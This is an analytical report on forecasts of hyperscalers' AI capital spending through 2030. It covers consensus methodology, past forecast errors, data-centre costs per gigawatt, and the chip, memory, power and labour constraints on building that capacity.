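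Alphabet has also signed $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, according to its October filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Spread evenly over 2027 to 2031, that would be $216 billion a year, slightly more than Alphabet plans to spend on capex in 2026. The comparison is loose because some of the payments fall later and commitments of this kind can include running costs such as electricity. Still, Alphabet would probably not have signed for so much if it expected to cut back sharply in 2028.

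Meta's latest results are more mixed. Revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter, but costs rose by 68%, and operating income fell from $20.5 billion to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in the release that "our investments are paying off", which doesn't suggest that the company will cut its spending. Another year like this would leave it less profit to spend, though.

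The year-end pace is a good guide to what the companies want to spend next year, but it doesn't commit them to spending that much, as Amy Hood made clear for Microsoft in July.

### How analysts' forecasts become a consensus

Analysts who follow Microsoft normally use a spreadsheet to forecast its revenue, costs and capital expenditure (capex) for each quarter. They focus on the next year or two because investors judge the company against those figures. For later years, many switch to simple annual assumptions, such as capex equal to a fixed percentage of revenue, or publish no forecasts.

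Data companies such as FactSet, LSEG and Bloomberg collect these figures and average them. Anyone who combines the averages into a total for the hyperscalers must then decide how to treat leases and fiscal years, which also complicate the 2026 figures. Vanguard does not name the companies in its chart or its data provider. It also labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, although the year was not over when the companies last reported.

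The average can mislead when fewer analysts publish for later years. Here is an invented example with three analysts, who all expect one company's spending to rise by 10% in 2029 (in billions of dollars):

| | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 200 | 220 |
| Second analyst | 250 | 275 |
| Third analyst | 300 | Not published |
| Consensus | 250 | 247.5 |

The consensus falls slightly even though no analyst forecasts a fall. If the third analyst had published the $330 billion figure, the consensus for 2029 would have been $275 billion. The consensus can also be biased upward, if the analysts with the lowest forecasts stop publishing.

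Averaging analysts' forecasts into a consensus also hides downturns. If half the analysts expect a sharp cut in 2028 followed by a recovery, and the other half expect the cut in 2030, the average is a fairly smooth line even though every analyst forecasts a boom and a bust.

### Whether the level path after 2027 is a real forecast

Vanguard's consensus forecast is $1.1 trillion for 2027, $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. It would be strange for analysts to agree on a small dip in 2029 and a recovery the next year. The pattern could easily come from a change in the set of analysts from year to year, or from rounding. If spending fell from $1.151 trillion to $1.149 trillion, rounding would make it appear on the chart as a drop of $100 billion.

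The same chart shows an earlier pause, when spending slipped from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023 before rising 56% in 2024. But in the consensus forecast, spending stays level for three years after 2027, following two years in which it grew by 87% and then by about 42%. Such an abrupt stop would need a cause, such as weak demand, a shortage of power or a lack of money, which can't be identified from an average of estimates.

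S&P Global Ratings' models generally assume a turning point in 2028, when revenue accelerates and capex growth moderates. S&P also expects all six companies to spend more cash than they bring in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, which would put pressure on them to slow down. This gives limited support to the idea of a plateau, because the turning point is an assumption and spending would still rise after it, only more slowly. From at least $1.2 trillion for the five companies in 2027, growth of only 10% a year would take spending to about $1.6 trillion in 2030.

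The wider forecasts also rise after 2027, or at least allow for a rise. Dell'Oro forecasts growth from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, or roughly 14% a year, though its 2030 figure seems to predate the latest increase in its 2026 forecast. Gartner's $6 trillion would fit steady growth of about 17% a year, ending near $1.9 trillion in 2030, but it would also fit a jump to $1.5 trillion in 2027 with no growth afterwards. Both firms include companies outside the ICICI total, so their totals could rise even if the five hyperscalers' spending stayed level. Business Journal Daily notes that younger AI cloud companies and government-backed projects are also expanding.

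Thin data and averaging therefore seem to explain the flat path better than a shared belief that spending will stop growing. The evidence for spending of about $1 trillion a year is stronger. The companies' year-end pace is already close to that amount, Alphabet has signed contracts into the 2030s, and S&P expects growth to slow but does not forecast a collapse. Spending could still fall sharply in 2029 or 2030, and analysts' averages are worst at showing that kind of event.

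The number of analysts behind each year's figure would help show whether the level path is a real forecast. If the same 30 people had published estimates for every year through 2030, it would be, even if a poor one. If 30 had published for 2027 and only four for 2030, the last points on the chart would be weak evidence of what Wall Street expects. Data providers normally record these counts, but Vanguard's chart does not include them.

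## How accurate have earlier forecasts of this spending been?

Since 2024, nearly all forecasts of the hyperscalers' capital spending have been too low, often by 30% or more. Each error below is the percentage by which spending exceeded the forecast, so spending of $130 billion after a forecast of $100 billion is a 30% error. Outcomes for 2026 are provisional because they include planned spending for the last months of the year.

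### Forecasts made in 2024

In November 2024 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would spend about $300 billion in 2025. The trade news site Data Center Dynamics gives the bank's figure for each company (amounts in billions of dollars):

| Company | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 62.6 | About 91.5 | 46% |
| Amazon | 96.4 | About 125 | 30% |
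| Meta | 52.3 | 70–72 | 34–38% |
| All three | 211.3 | About 288 | 36% |

The outcomes for Amazon and Meta are the companies' guidance from late 2025. The table omits Microsoft because it is unclear whether the bank's $89.9 billion forecast includes finance leases. Including leases, Microsoft spent about $73 billion in the second half of 2025 alone, so it probably exceeded the forecast too.

Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026 was much further off. According to Kim's *Big Tech is going wild on AI spending next year and beyond*, the bank expected the four companies to spend $336.5 billion. That would have been only about 12% more than in 2025. Their plans now total as much as $740 billion, 120% more than the forecast.

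Kim also mentions a 2024 forecast by the research firm Bernstein that large technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion over five years. The hyperscalers spent $657 billion in 2024 and 2025, by Vanguard's count, and another $330 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tiger Brokers' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. If Bernstein's five years began in 2024, spending reached $1 trillion in about half that time. The forecast was still correct because "more than $1 trillion" has no upper limit. ICICI's projection for the years after 2027 also sets no upper limit.

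The average Wall Street forecast was no better. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, it implied spending growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). By Vanguard's figures, spending grew 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, so it exceeded the forecasts by about 30% and 44%.

### The $600 billion forecast for 2026

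At the end of 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* described spending of more than $600 billion by the five companies in 2026 as "widely forecast". Its growth rate and its estimate of AI's share match those in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025), a November report from the credit research firm CreditSights that forecast $602 billion. The widely repeated number may therefore have come from a single firm. It was also higher than the consensus, which Goldman Sachs put at $527 billion in December.

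ICICI's $729 billion for 2026 is 21% above CreditSights' forecast, but the two figures probably use different definitions. CreditSights put 2025 spending at $443 billion, well above Vanguard's $416 billion, which suggests that CreditSights counts Microsoft's finance leases. ICICI's total seems to leave them out. The companies' guidance includes them and, with an allowance for Oracle, comes to roughly $780 billion, about 30% above CreditSights' forecast. The gap rises to about 32% after adding back the roughly $15 billion that Microsoft removed from its 2026 guidance in July by reclassifying leases.

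The consensus forecast was off by more. In a later article, Goldman Sachs put the 2026 consensus at about $800 billion, 52% above the December figure.

CreditSights corrected most of its error within three months. In January 2026 its estimate was still about $620 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta then published their guidance for the year, and in early February *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) raised the estimate to about $750 billion. That was 4% below the companies' October plans, or 6% below with Microsoft's leases added back. Before the guidance came out, Chalfin and Pugh's estimates for all three companies were well above the consensus, but the guidance exceeded even those estimates.

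ICICI projected 2027 spending before the companies had issued guidance for that year. Forecasts made at a similar stage for 2025 and 2026 were too low by roughly 30% to 50%.

### Forecasts for the end of the decade

In September 2025 Citigroup raised its forecast of large technology companies' AI infrastructure spending through 2029 from $2.3 trillion to $2.8 trillion, according to Singh and Jose in *Citigroup forecasts Big Tech's AI spending to cross US$2.8 trillion by 2029*. The bank also expected the hyperscalers' AI spending to reach $490 billion, apparently per year, by the end of 2026.

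If three-quarters of the five companies' capital expenditure goes to AI, their 2026 guidance includes about $585 billion of AI spending, and Citigroup's earlier forecast for that year was off by about 19%. Citigroup had raised its forecast to more than $630 billion by March 2026, according to East & Partners' *Rapid AI Adoption Lifts Citigroup Capex and Revenue Forecasts* (2026).

Citigroup's $2.8 trillion total may prove more accurate than its 2026 forecast. If three-quarters of capital spending is again assumed to go to AI, ICICI's minimum implies about $2.85 trillion of AI spending from 2026 to 2029, and Vanguard's consensus implies about $3.1 trillion. Citigroup could be too low for 2026 and still come close for the whole period if growth stops after 2027. The comparison is approximate because Citigroup based its total on a worldwide need for 55 gigawatts of new capacity, at about $50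 billion per gigawatt, and companies other than the hyperscalers will build some of that capacity.

In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* forecast that worldwide spending on data centres would pass $1 trillion a year by 2029. About a year later, the firm expected spending to approach that amount in 2026, three years earlier than it had first forecast.

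### How TrendForce's forecast for 2026 changed

TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2026 six times in a year. It began with eight companies in TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) and added ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, by May 2026. To keep the set of companies constant, the last column applies each growth rate to the roughly $465 billion that the nine companies spent in 2025 (amounts in billions of dollars):

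| Date of forecast | Companies | Published total for 2026 | Growth | Total for nine companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | Above 520 | 24% | About 575 |
| November 2025 | 8 | Above 600 | 40% | About 650 |
| February 2026 | 8 | Above 710 | 61% | About 750 |
| May 2026 | 9 | About 830 | 79% | About 830 |
| Early August 2026 | 9 | Above 886.7 | About 90% | About 885 |
| Late August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 98% | About 920 |
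| October 2026 | 9 | Above 957 | 106% | About 957 |

The latest figure is 66% above the one from a year earlier.

TrendForce raised its forecast in November 2025 in response to the companies' quarterly results. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all increased their 2025 guidance, and Meta expected a further sharp rise in 2026, according to TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025). TrendForce raised its forecast again in February 2026, after the companies issued new guidance for that year. Its forecasts for Alphabet and Meta in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) are both near the middle of the ranges those companies had just published.

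The May increase, from 61% to 79%, again followed higher guidance. Alphabet raised its range by $5 billion and Meta by $10 billion. Microsoft announced that it planned to spend $190 billion, of which TrendForce attributed about $25 billion to more expensive components. TrendForce also expected Amazon to spend more than $230 billion. That is above even Amazon's October plan, so it may prove too high.

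The May figure is probably too high because TrendForce seems to have compared Microsoft's 2026 spending including finance leases with its 2025 spending excluding them. TrendForce calculated that $190 billion in 2026 would be growth of about 130% for Microsoft, which implies that the company spent only about $83 billion in 2025. That is too low to include finance leases, because Microsoft spent $73 billion including leases in the second half of 2025 alone. Every $10 billion missing from the 2025 total adds about four percentage points to TrendForce's latest growth rate for the nine companies.

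By early August, Alphabet had raised its guidance again, to as much as $205 billion. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce attributed the higher spending to continued investment in AI data centres, GPU clusters and liquid cooling. TrendForce also described a new round of AI investment in China, where it expected the four companies' budgets to grow by more than 80%.

Higher prices had become an important cause by late August. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reported that contract prices for server memory were on course to rise by about 270% in 2026, after rising 64% in the second half of 2025. Those increases are more plausible than the share of spending in the headline, which is hard to believe. TrendForce put memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure for 2026, or about $430 billion, but it valued all the servers produced worldwide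 at $639 billion. That would leave little money for the processors.

TrendForce explained the October increase to 106% only in general terms, as larger investment in servers and AI infrastructure. It gave more specific reasons for its higher 2027 growth rate, citing more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments to suppliers, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026).

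Forecasts of server shipments changed far less than forecasts of spending. In August TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in AI server shipments in 2026 from 28% to nearly 31%, and in October to 32.2%. Its forecast for spending growth rose by 27 percentage points between May and October. Buildings and other equipment account for some of the difference, and newer servers are larger and more powerful. But a good part of the error in the spending forecasts seems to come from the cost of each server.

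### Why the forecasts kept coming in low

Analysts repeatedly expected growth in hyperscalers' spending to slow soon. In late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, they expected it to fall from 75% in the third quarter to 49% in the fourth and 25% by the end of 2026. By the summer of 2026, they expected $469 billion of spending in the second half of the year, more than in all of 2025. FactSet (2026) found that the expected peak in growth kept moving later as the companies raised their guidance. In the latest consensus forecast, growth peaks in 2026.

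Early forecasts tend to be low. Over the past decade, analysts raised their first estimates of the five companies' capital expenditure by an average of 33%, according to Tiger Brokers. They have already raised their fiscal 2027 estimates by an average of 183%, nearly tripling them, though a very large revision for one company could account for much of that average.

Until the companies publish guidance for a new year, a cautious growth rate is also a safe choice for an analyst, because many others will use a similar one. Orsi (2025), in *Chart of the week*, found that forecasts for the five companies' 2026 spending had risen by 60% in twelve months and correctly predicted that they would rise again after the latest results.

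### When forecasts erred the other way

In the American telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, the industry expected far too much growth. After Congress opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, many companies laid fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes, because they expected internet traffic to surge. Executives at WorldCom, whose UUNET division ran one of the largest internet networks, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in a 1998 report.

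Internet traffic doubled about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, which is more than twelvefold growth in a year. In 1998, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, and a colleague estimated that it was only doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the earlier rate and eightfold at the later one.

Capital spending by American telecommunications companies peaked in 2000 and fell by roughly half by 2003. Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, was still preparing for rapid growth in late 2000. In early 2001 its revenue fell about 30% from one quarter to the next, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

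Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust, but the companies had built for much faster growth, and new equipment let each strand of fibre carry many more signals at once. Prices for capacity collapsed as a result. Many of the companies had borrowed heavily and had little profit to rely on when investors stopped lending. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest American bankruptcy until then. It had also recorded billions of dollars of running costs as capital expenditure, overstating its investment.

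Relative to the economy, the AI boom is similar in size to the telecommunications boom. Goldman Sachs calculated in December 2025 that hyperscaler spending would need to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecommunications peak. The companies' guidance is higher than that, but it includes spending abroad and on things other than AI. Goldman later estimated that all companies together will invest $581 billion in AI inside the United States in 2026, which is 17% below the $700 billion.

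Forecasts in both booms also share a weakness, their reliance on a few years of very fast growth in demand. Better fibre equipment reduced the need for new equipment in the earlier boom, and more efficient chips or AI models could do the same now. Companies could then need less new equipment than they planned for, even if demand for computing keeps rising.

The largest hyperscalers are in a stronger position than the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s. They have profitable businesses outside AI, although their spending has begun to exceed the cash they bring in. They also report that customers want more capacity than they can supply, whereas much of the 1990s fibre sat unused for years. Servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than fibre, so the companies must keep buying them just to maintain capacity. This could soften a fall in spending, but overbuilt capacity would also lose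 its value sooner.

### What a run of low forecasts shows

The errors for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be, because they all come from a single boom and the forecasters used much of the same guidance. A cautious analyst of the telecommunications industry would probably have forecast too little spending every year in the late 1990s and far too much in 2001.

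Adding 30% to 50%, the size of the recent errors, to ICICI's $1.069 trillion for 2027 gives $1.39 trillion to $1.60 trillion. The low end is close to what TrendForce's forecast implies for the five companies. This correction makes sense only if the boom continues. If spending instead peaked at $1.069 trillion in 2027 and then halved in three years, as telecommunications spending did, it would be about $535 billion in 2030. That is more than the companies spent in 2025 but only about half of ICICI's minimum, and the higher forecast would be even further off.

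The record of earlier forecasts is more useful for 2027 than for 2030. The companies were already spending quickly at the end of 2026, and forecasts made before they publish guidance for the next year have recently been too low. But part of the 2026 error came from rising memory prices, and those increases are slowing. Evertiq lists a rise of 93–98% for one common type of server memory in the first quarter of 2026 and a forecast rise of only 3–8% in the fourth. The specialised memory used in AI chips could still become 70–140% more expensive in 2027, so prices could again make forecasts too low.

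## What would $1 trillion a year buy, and could it be built?

If three-quarters of the $1.069 trillion that ICICI projects for 2027 goes into AI, as in 2026, that share would pay for roughly 20 gigawatts of new AI data centres. That is about 30% of the load of all the world's data centres in 2024. Chips, memory and electrical equipment are all in short supply, but current construction forecasts are consistent with adding that much capacity.

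### What goes into an AI data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the calculations of AI models, which are mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. It has thousands of simple units that all multiply at once, whereas an ordinary processor, or CPU, has at most a few hundred more powerful cores. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, which first became common for computer graphics, are accelerators, and so are Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeno.

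Accelerators can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, a tall cabinet of servers, so that they work almost as a single machine. A rack costs about $7.5 million and draws about 220 kilowatts, according to an October report by Bernstein that 财联社 summarised. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) says older racks often drew 5–10 kilowatts. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and air cannot carry enough of it away from the new racks, so builders now pipe liquid to the chips.

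A data centre that draws one gigawatt holds about 3,557 Rubin racks. Multiplying Bernstein's cost for each part of a rack by that number, and adding its estimates for the building, gives this breakdown:

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| CPUs, cooling and other parts inside the racks | $2.1 billion | 5% |
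| Land and building | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling outside the racks | $1.8 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Total | $39.5 billion | 100% |

The contents of the racks account for about two-thirds of the cost. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* splits about $716 billion of capital spending nearly the same way, with 70% for computing hardware and networking and 30% for physical infrastructure. Memory's 16% share is about a third of the 47% that TrendForce gave for the cloud companies in August, which is another reason to doubt TrendForce's figure.

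### What a gigawatt costs

Recent estimates look further apart than they are, because forecasters count a data centre's gigawatts in two ways. Bernstein and Van Nieuwerburgh count all the power it draws, including for cooling. The research group Epoch AI counts only the power for computing equipment, so its one-gigawatt data centre draws about 1.14 gigawatts at full load. That data centre would cost nearly $38 billion to build, according to a chart by the Chinese news service 格隆汇 that 金融界 published in November.

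Bank of America estimates a cost of $49 million per megawatt of computing capacity, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026). That wording suggests the bank also leaves out the power used for cooling. If so, its estimate comes to $41–43 billion per gigawatt of total power.

| Estimate (2026) | Accelerators | Published cost per gigawatt | Cost per gigawatt of total power |
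|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, October | Nvidia Vera Rubin | $39.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Bernstein, October | Google TPU v7 | $39.0 billion | $39.0 billion |
| Bernstein, October | Nvidia GB200 | $36.5 billion | $36.5 billion |
| Bernstein, October | AMD Helios | $35.7 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Bernstein, October | OpenAI Jalapeno | $34.6 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | Nvidia GB300 | $41 billion | $41 billion |
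| Epoch AI, November | Nvidia GB200 | Nearly $38 billion | About $33 billion |
| Bank of America, October | Not stated | $49 billion | $41–43 billion |

Bloomberg Intelligence estimates a cost of more than $30 billion for a site in Abilene, Texas, according to 新浪网's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). About $40 billion per gigawatt seems the best estimate for 2027, when the hyperscalers will be buying many Rubin systems and TPUs.

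Estimates were higher earlier in the year. In June Bernstein put a Rubin data centre at about $47 billion per gigawatt, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). The chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn also cited $47 billion, according to 董, in *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元*. He used the same number of racks and price per rack as Bernstein, so his figure is probably not independent. Bernstein had lowered its estimate by October, mainly because it expected cheaper HBM and counted less storage in each rack. The storage reduction is partly a change in what the estimate covers, and the omitted storage would still cost money.

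Cheaper chips do little to reduce the cost per gigawatt. A Google TPU system costs about $2.7 million, little more than a third of the price of a Rubin rack, but it draws only about 80 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre therefore needs nearly 9,800 of them, which brings the total cost to within about $500 million of that of an Nvidia data centre. These figures compare data centres of equal electrical size, which may do very different amounts of computing.

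### How much capacity the money would buy

At $40 billion per gigawatt, $1.069 trillion would pay for about 27 gigawatts if the companies spent all of it on new AI data centres. If a quarter went to other things, the remaining $800 billion or so would pay for 20 gigawatts. That figure would be 23 gigawatts at $35 billion per gigawatt and 19 at $43 billion.

Even 20 gigawatts is probably a little too high. Some of the money will replace worn-out or obsolete servers, which adds no electrical capacity, and some will buy land and buildings that open after 2027. Companies also hold spare chips. In October ServerNews reported that tens of thousands of Nvidia accelerators in a Meta cluster sat idle as spares for chips that fail.

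Leasing, by contrast, increases the capacity a given budget can cover. When a hyperscaler equips a building it rents under an operating lease, its capital spending includes the roughly $27 billion of equipment inside but little of the other $13 billion. If a quarter of the new capacity were in such buildings, the same budget would cover about 22 gigawatts.

The Foxconn chairman estimated the world's data-centre load at about 68 gigawatts in 2024 and expected it to reach 174 by 2030, an increase of nearly 18 gigawatts a year. At that pace, the load would be about 104 gigawatts at the end of 2026, including data centres that do no AI work. The five companies alone would then add nearly a fifth to that total in 2027.

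ICICI's minimum of $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030 would pay for about 75 gigawatts at today's cost. Adding that to the 104 gigawatts gives 179, which is more than the chairman's forecast for the whole world, even without counting what others build. The projection fits better with the Bank of America Institute's forecast that worldwide capacity will exceed 200 gigawatts by 2030.

### Why spending can rise faster than capacity

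TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 partly because of higher prices. It expects revenue from AI servers to rise 92%, from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by almost 36%, according to EconoTimes. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more.

Bernstein's estimates of the power capacity of AI equipment shipped worldwide give another measure of volume:

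| Growth over the previous year | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of nine cloud companies (TrendForce) | 106% | 60% |
| AI servers shipped (TrendForce) | 32% | Almost 36% |
| Power capacity of AI equipment shipped (Bernstein) | 31% | 22% |

In 2026 spending grows more than three times as fast as either server shipments or their power capacity. In 2027 it grows about 1.7 times as fast as shipments and 2.7 times as fast as power capacity. The market research firm IDC found a similar pattern in the whole server market in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue rose 52% from a year earlier but the number of servers rose only 15%.

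A more expensive server may be a better one, so it helps to compare prices for the same model. In late 2025 Bernstein put the computing hardware in a GB200 rack at $3.4 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). By October 2026 Bernstein's estimate for a GB200 rack was $4.13 million, or 21% more, although the newer figure may include more parts.

At the old price, a company could buy about 29,400 of these racks for $100 billion. If it spent $147 billion a year later at the new price, it would get about 35,600. Its spending would rise by 47%, as ICICI projects for the five companies in 2027, but the computing capacity it buys would rise by only 21% because each rack costs more.

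The result changes if the company buys the latest model. By Bernstein's figures, a Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack but can do 3.5 times as much arithmetic. The same $147 billion would buy about 19,500 Rubin racks, with 2.3 times the computing power of the previous year's purchase. Spending can therefore grow faster than the number of servers and gigawatts, and computing power can grow faster than spending. However, the 3.5 figure is a theoretical maximum, and real programs rarely reach it.

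Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year, mainly because it sold more of them and to a lesser extent because prices rose.

When companies pay for equipment in advance, they spend the money before they get the capacity. If a company pays a memory maker $10 billion in 2027 for chips that arrive in 2028, the payment adds no capacity until 2028. A forecaster who counts it as 2027 capital spending will make it look as if more new computers were added that year than actually were.

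### Advanced chips and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced accelerators. Advanced packaging then joins each accelerator to its HBM on a shared base. Either step can delay the finished product, and a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. In May 2026, the website that published 董's article ran a report that Nvidia expected supply of Vera Rubin to be tight throughout the product's life.

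Orders for AI servers far exceed deliveries. In the three months to the end of July, Dell delivered $16.4 billion of AI servers and took $60.9 billion of new orders. Its backlog reached $95 billion, which would take nearly six quarters to deliver at that rate.

The hyperscalers are responding by designing more of their own chips. TrendForce expects Google to use more TPUs through 2027, Amazon to buy more of its own chips alongside Nvidia's, and Meta to adopt its own designs faster in 2027, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*. These chips give the companies an alternative to Nvidia and may lower their costs, but they do little to ease the manufacturing shortage, because most of them need the same kind of production, packaging and memory as Nvidia's.

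The supply of AI equipment is still growing. Bernstein expects worldwide shipments to need 35.5 gigawatts of data-centre power in 2026 and 43.3 in 2027, up from 27 in 2025. The five companies' 20 gigawatts would be a little under half of the 2027 total.

Those shipment estimates may be too high. In Bernstein's own model, racks cost $22–27 billion per gigawatt, so 35.5 gigawatts would cost roughly $780–960 billion. TrendForce expects only $479 billion of AI server revenue for 2026. Networking and storage outside the servers could explain part of the difference, but probably less than half. The $920 billion TrendForce expects for 2027 would buy about 34 gigawatts of Rubin racks, and the five companies would need nearly 60% of that capacity.

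### Memory

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and most other working memory. HBM takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less capacity for ordinary memory. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the investment boom had raised prices for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips.

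The shortage varies by type of memory. In October Bernstein cut its assumed price for the HBM in Rubin racks by 36%, from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte, after suppliers reported weaker pricing than it had expected. The same report raised its assumed price for ordinary server memory by 11%. In June Bernstein had warned that a shortage of LPDDR, the low-power memory beside Rubin's CPUs, could limit later expansion.

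Buyers are paying in advance to secure supply, and some are changing their designs. OpenAI's Jalapeno system connects more chips directly and keeps more data in their working memory, so it needs less flash storage and less networking between systems. This saves some scarce parts but uses more HBM, about 27.6 terabytes per system compared with 20.7 in a Rubin rack.

### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

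A 200-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American homes, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. At that rate, 20 gigawatts of data centres would use as much as 17 million homes. Before connecting a data centre, a utility must check that its network can carry the load, and often has to build substations and high-voltage lines. Many utilities take longer to do this than developers take to build the data centre. In June the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, which publishes C-Level's *Investimentos globais em data centers devem superar US$ 2 trilhões até 2028* (2026), reported that factories and data centres were competing for grid access, with waits of up to five years.

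Companies can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site, usually from gas, but the equipment is scarce too. In 2025 buyers commonly waited two years or more for a large transformer, and makers of large gas turbines were booking orders for 2028 and beyond. Two of the main turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, have been increasing production. Makers of generators, switchgear and chillers are also selling much more to data centres, according to *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (Collins, 2026).

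The hyperscalers can afford to pay much more for power if they get it sooner. At a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Bernstein puts the electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre at about $1.3 billion a year. The cost of a Rubin data centre, spread over six years, is $6.6 billion a year. Doubling the electricity bill would raise the combined yearly cost by only about 16%, which may be cheaper than leaving finished buildings and chips idle.

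Vincent (2026), in *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase*, describes a growing number of projects that start with a power source and add the data centre to it, with small gas generators that developers can install in stages. C-Level reported in October that Google has agreed to pay for reductions in electricity use elsewhere to make room for its data centres.

Scarce power also favours newer chips. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin produces roughly ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The figure is the seller's own, and the gain will depend on the task, but a company that can't get more power has good reason to replace its existing chips with newer ones.

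These limits slow construction but don't stop it. Bernstein expects the United States to add about 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 and 26 in 2027, even though power and policy may delay some projects. About three-quarters of the capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025 was in the United States, according to Arnold (2026) of the research firm BloombergNEF. If the five companies placed the same share of their 20 gigawatts there, they would need 15 of the 26 gigawatts Bernstein expects in 2027, leaving 11 for everyone else.

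That is tight but possible. TrendForce's forecast, which implies about $1.38 trillion for the five companies, would need roughly 19 of the 26. Developers are also looking abroad. OpenAI, for example, has a partnership with the data-centre company Firmus that covers Australia, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia.

Forecasts of electricity use are more cautious. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use nearly twice as much electricity by 2030 and says bottlenecks limit the more aggressive scenarios, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of 183 gigawatts completed in the United States by 2032 is hard to reconcile with the agency's forecast, even if data centres run below full load.

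### Skilled labour

Data centres need far more electricians than ordinary buildings of the same size, and an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. The companies can't train many new electricians by the end of 2027, so until then they have to attract existing ones from other work.

Cutbacks in other construction are making data centres easier to build. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that spending on American non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22%. Some of the workers freed by these cutbacks can move to data centres, although many of the largest sites are far from the cities where they live.

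The companies are also paying for training and trying to reduce the work on site. Google said in 2025 that it would help train 30,000 new electrical apprentices. In October ServerNews reported that Nvidia had cut the time to deploy an AI data centre from six months to two weeks. That presumably means installing the equipment in a finished building, since constructing the building takes much longer.

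### Local opposition and the November 2026 elections

Collyns (2026) writes in *Data Centers* that the boom has set off heated opposition in the United States. People near a proposed site often object to its noise, its use of water and land, and the prospect of higher electricity bills.

They also get few permanent jobs in return. In Epoch AI's model, a data centre that costs nearly $38 billion pays about $40 million a year in wages and $143 million in taxes. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax on the equipment, because most states exempt it. Those exemptions help states attract data centres but reduce what the public gains from them.

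In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). But AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Reuters reported that investors worried the result would slow construction.

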